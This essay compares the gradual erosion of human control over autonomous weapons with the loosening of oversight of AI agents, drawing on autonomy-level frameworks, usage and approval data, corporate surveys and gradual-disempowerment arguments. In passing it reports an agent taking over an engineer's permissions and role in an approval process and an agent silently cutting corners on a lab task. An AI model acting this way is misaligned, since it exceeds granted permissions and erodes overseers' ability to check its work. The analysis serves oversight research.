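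It is harder to establish that practice has *lowered* the standard. Many of these systems were in service decades before anyone wrote about meaningful human control, so there was no earlier, stricter standard for them to erode. The evidence better fits the idea that existing weapons kept the standard modest from the start. A clearer test would be whether governments now accept less human control over attack drones than they did ten years ago.

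### Control before launch

One answer to Bode and Watts is that they look for control in the wrong place. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, argues that humans always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. On this view, debates about humans in or out of the loop focus too much on the last seconds of an attack. Nobody supervises a mine or an artillery shell after release either, and a commander who sends an autonomous weapon against an enemy headquarters, within fixed boundaries, makes much the same kind of decision as one who shells it. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, likewise argues that people can remain in control of such systems and responsible for them when the systems extend human will.

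The argument works well when the commander's instructions are narrow. An order to attack anything that looks like a tank inside one military compound during the next ten minutes leaves the machine little to decide. The argument is weaker when the order is to search a large area for hours, because the commander knows much less about what the weapon will find. Humans designed and launched both weapons, but they have much less control over the second.

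Deveraux also wants the Pentagon to redefine the loop as everything people consider in designing and using a weapon, "precluding the possibility of a weapon not being under human control". Under that definition, no reduction in the operator's role could count as a loss of control, so creep would be impossible to detect.

The practical proposals are better than the definition. Deveraux says Directive 3000.09 has detailed rules for developing autonomous weapons but very few for using them, and recommends certified operators, clear authority to launch, restrictions for each mission, and investigations when something goes wrong. Staff would complete a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas and how long a weapon may operate without human contact. If armies kept those checklists, reviewers could see whether the engagement areas and the time allowed without human contact had grown over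 the years. But Deveraux would let brigade or even battalion commanders launch the less controversial weapons, and officers at that level may not see the trend across the whole force.

### Fixed limits or flexible judgement

Commanders like flexible standards because battles differ, but such standards can drift over time. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, proposed a fixed standard that would have Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to defences that cannot wait that long. ARI cites research, including a laboratory study of automated driving, to argue that people need at least about three seconds to develop even minimal awareness of a situation and gain little more after about seven.

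A number in a statute stays the same until legislators vote to change it, and software can log whether crews had the time. But five seconds is very little. In the invented example, the pilot with six drones has exactly five seconds for each suggestion, so the rota that reduced the pilot to a near-formality would comply. ARI itself writes that manual control of the Patriot became practically meaningless when crews had ten seconds or less. It presents five seconds as a bare minimum and adds that operators also need training, good displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine. Designers may still treat the minimum as the normal allowance, which is how Bode and Huelss would expect a standard to form. The exclusion for urgent defence would also leave out most of the weapons that Bode and Watts studied.

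The Red Cross proposes limits on targets and places instead of seconds. Under its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, an update that added soldiers to the drone's target list would be illegal, however small the change in code. Its restriction to places without civilians would rule out the searches near villages, without anyone having to judge whether they differed "substantially" from what someone had approved. These limits would be much harder to weaken in small steps, but they wouldn't address the case where the pilot still approves every target.

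Governments have not yet agreed to a fixed limit of this kind. On 21 November 2026, after five days of talks in Geneva, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The conference president, Julien Thoni, said the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states may regulate rather than ban.

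About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement doesn't settle whether the rules will be binding. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that some observers and former officers want states to consider a process outside the convention, which requires consensus for every decision. States negotiated a ban on anti-personnel mines this way in 1997, but the United States, Russia and Israel have never joined it.

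## Is the same thing happening with AI agents?

A user can increase an AI agent's autonomy in an afternoon by giving it a longer task, connecting it to an email account or a database, and telling it to stop asking for approval before each action. The agent makes more decisions between checks when its task is longer, and its mistakes affect more systems when it has more tools. Without approvals, nobody sees an action before it happens. These changes need no contract or budget, so there is even less to prompt a review than when an army updates a weapon's software.

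### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe five levels of autonomy, based on the role an agent leaves to its user. They show how one agent would handle the same request, for a research report on generative AI, at each level.

| User's role | What the user does | What the user has lost since the level before |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans the work and makes the decisions, with help from the agent on request | Nothing |
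| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over the agent's part at any time | Direction of every step |
| Consultant | Gives feedback on the agent's plan, answers its questions and requests changes | The ability to take over directly |
| Approver | Supplies passwords, clears obstacles and signs off consequential actions | A say in the plan |
| Observer | Reads the logs and can press an emergency stop | Any way to correct the agent without shutting it down |

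The step from consultant to approver probably matters most for creep. A consultant discusses which literature the agent should explore, while an approver learns that the agent has already picked its datasets and a report format, and only has to confirm the format. The approver still consents to every consequential action, but the agent has made most of the choices that led to it. Feng and colleagues worry that users who lose interest will end up "rubber stamping". An approver who clicks yes without reading has in effect become an observer, even though nobody changed a setting.

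They argue that autonomy is a design decision and doesn't have to rise with capability, because a developer can make even a very capable agent consult its user before every step. They propose recording the decision in an "autonomy certificate", a digital document that sets the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would give an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, a working copy of the agent and evidence that it stays within the claimed level. The body would then run its own tests. In one kind of test, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, then gets a little more help from a user in each round until it succeeds often enough. Its level is based on the smallest amount of help it needs to reach that success rate.

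A developer who changed the tools or the environment would have to renew the certificate. This is a clearer trigger for review than the word "substantially" in the Pentagon's directive. But minor updates could get a faster review that relies on the previous version's approval, so the baseline could shift a little with each update, as it did with the invented drone. Because the certificate describes the agent's behavior, it also would not show that the user had stopped reading the agent's requests.

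### What the data show

Some of the best data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions with the AI company's models, many of them in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

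Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop checking every action in advance and instead watch the work and step in when necessary. That is plausible, but interruptions are an imperfect measure of supervision. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases), while 17% of interruptions were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input. And people who reach 750 sessions were probably keener on the tool from the start, so the figures may partly reflect existing differences between users rather than the effect of experience.

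The longest stretches of independent work grew too. Turns at the 99.9th percentile lengthened from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before falling back somewhat, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests that users' trust and habits contributed as well as better technology. Anthropic's own staff also intervened less, from 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

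In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default on most of its subscription plans, so that software, rather than the user, checks each action. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change with data on how little user approval achieved. Users approved 97% of permission requests, though they rejected 39% of Claude's proposed plans. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The gap between the testers and the automatic check is very large, but the testers may have cared less than usual because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic had a product to promote.

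Companies seem to be loosening their rules as well, although the evidence comes from a vendor that sells tools for controlling agents. JumpCloud's *AI Agents Are Entering Critical Workflows. Who’s Governing Them?*, released in July 2026, surveyed 800 IT leaders at American and British organisations with 200 to 2,500 employees. The share that required human review before high-risk actions fell from 40% to 25% in six months. The share that allowed such actions with no human review rose from 11% to 26%. The most common arrangement, at 44%, was automated review afterwards.

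JumpCloud calls these trends only "directional", because the questions and the sample changed between surveys. The headline of its press release, *New Study* (2026), goes too far in claiming that most organisations have "abandoned" human oversight, since only 40% had required prior human review in the first place. JumpCloud also reports that human approval is less common in key business uses (29%) than in testing (48%). That may reflect trust earned during testing, but mistakes also do more harm in key business uses.

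Logs and surveys can measure how often people approve an agent's actions, but not whether they understood what they approved. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary lab tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across all the flies. It used only one fly. By chance that fly was close to average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin, and the scientists found the error only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

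Such reviews take a lot of work. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. They argue that a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. They want developers to provide readable records, and employers to give supervisors enough time and the authority to stop an agent. The fieldwork shows how hard agents are to supervise, but it can't show whether supervision is declining, because the team was testing agents rather than gradually handing work over to them.

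### Does using agents wear down the people who oversee them?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". As in Hawley's account of air defence, people lose skills they no longer practise. An agent's users also face a stream of approvals that tires them and teaches them little. This goes further than automation bias, because someone who has lost the skill may miss an error even when checking carefully.

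Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they do not claim to have observed it. Developers commonly train AI systems on people's reactions. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful checking even less likely.

Much of their evidence for declining skills comes from related settings, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Anthropic's experiment supports part of the argument, but the drop from 17% to 5% happened within single sessions, which looks like temporary fatigue rather than a lasting loss of skill. Experienced users interrupt more often, which is weak evidence against the argument, though nobody knows whether they interrupt at the right moments.

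Perhaps people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. They are right that the comparison is weak. But fast improvement doesn't mean people can't adapt, and programmers who have had hundreds of sessions with agents have evidently changed how they work.

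The objection that software can do the checking is harder to answer, because in Anthropic's experiment software did it far better than people. Mitchell and colleagues also favour automatic checks, but only for things that require no judgement. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and those are the reviews where lost skill would do the most harm. Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies such as regular work without the agent, enforced breaks, and planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. A company that planted such errors for several years could also find out whether its reviewers were getting worse.

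### Could a whole society lose influence this way?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to society. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought to function, so they cannot neglect people for long.

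If AI replaces human labour, both kinds of influence weaken. People who earn less have less to spend, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Firms that insist on strict human oversight lose business to firms that don't. The firms that gain it can spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion, which makes the change harder to stop. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could permanently lose its influence this way even if no AI system tried to seize power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post, endorses their point that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and that this constraint would disappear if AI made human labour obsolete.

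The argument resembles autonomy creep because each employer decides only about its own staff and software, and nobody decides on the overall result. But a defence minister could in principle review every weapon in an army, while no one has comparable authority over an economy, let alone a culture.

The weakest step is probably the one from lost jobs to lost power. Shareholders and politicians want to keep their own power, and they can hand over daily management without giving up the right to take it back. If AI systems faithfully serve their owners, the owners can also ask to be warned before they adopt an arrangement that would leave no human in charge. A few people might then hold most of the power, which could be very bad for everyone else, but humans would not have lost it altogether.

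Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition displaces leaders who resist handing over control. This argument holds only if keeping control is expensive and slower organisations can't survive alongside faster ones, which is not true of every market. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption looks fairly safe at present, but progress alone does not determine who will control the profits or the laws.

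### Where agents differ from weapons

A programmer who switches off approvals on a personal project is making a decision they have the authority to make, so this isn't autonomy creep, however large the change. Anthropic also chose its new default openly, announcing it along with instructions for reversing it.

People can also undo much of what agents do, unlike a missile strike. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions in a sample of nearly a million were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But that is still about 8,000 actions, and the estimate came from Claude, which looked at each action in isolation. Nearly half the sample was software engineering, where people can test the work and restore an earlier version. A mistake that is easy to reverse today may be hard to reverse once a company has relied on it for months.

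Moving from approval to monitoring may be sensible where people can test and reverse the work. A programmer can let an agent finish, run some tests and discard the result, whereas a Patriot crew had seconds to judge a radar track. Anthropic argues that rules should not require approval of every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would rather the rules focus on whether people can monitor and intervene. The company benefits from lighter rules, but its testers' poor record supports its argument that approvals don't necessarily improve safety.

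*Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives five criteria for how much autonomy an action justifies: its consequences, whether someone can reverse it, how urgent it is, how easily someone can verify the result, and whether an adversary might interfere. By these criteria, an agent could reasonably draft code unsupervised in a test environment, but should probably ask before paying a new supplier.

### Who decides on the total?

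Autonomy creep in the full sense could happen inside organisations, where the comparison with weapons is closest. Suppose a company's purchasing department lets an agent choose suppliers for small orders, and the finance department lets another agent pay any invoice that matches an order. Later, the IT department connects the two systems to save retyping. Each manager had the authority to make their own change. But the company's software can now pick a supplier and pay it without any employee noticing, and no director decided that it should.

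There are signs that something similar is already happening with AI agents. An IT executive in healthcare told JumpCloud that much adoption was happening "organically across departments", which made it difficult to track. Only 21% of the organisations surveyed had governance controls for the accounts that agents and other software use. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and agents, describes how permissions that users grant for one purpose gradually extend to broader activities. In one of its cases, an agent took over an engineer's permissions and place in an approval process. The process still formally had its second person, but that person no longer made the decision. None of these sources measures how often the combined autonomy of a company's agents has grown without a decision, because that would require comparing everything the agents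 can collectively do with what the company's directors approved.

Anthropic lets administrators set one default for a whole organisation or turn the automatic mode off. But an administrator who ignores the notice about a new default may end up accepting it. JumpCloud recommends giving every agent a named human owner, which would make it clear whom to call when an agent causes a problem. In the purchasing example, though, both agents could have diligent owners, and neither owner would be responsible for what the two agents do together.
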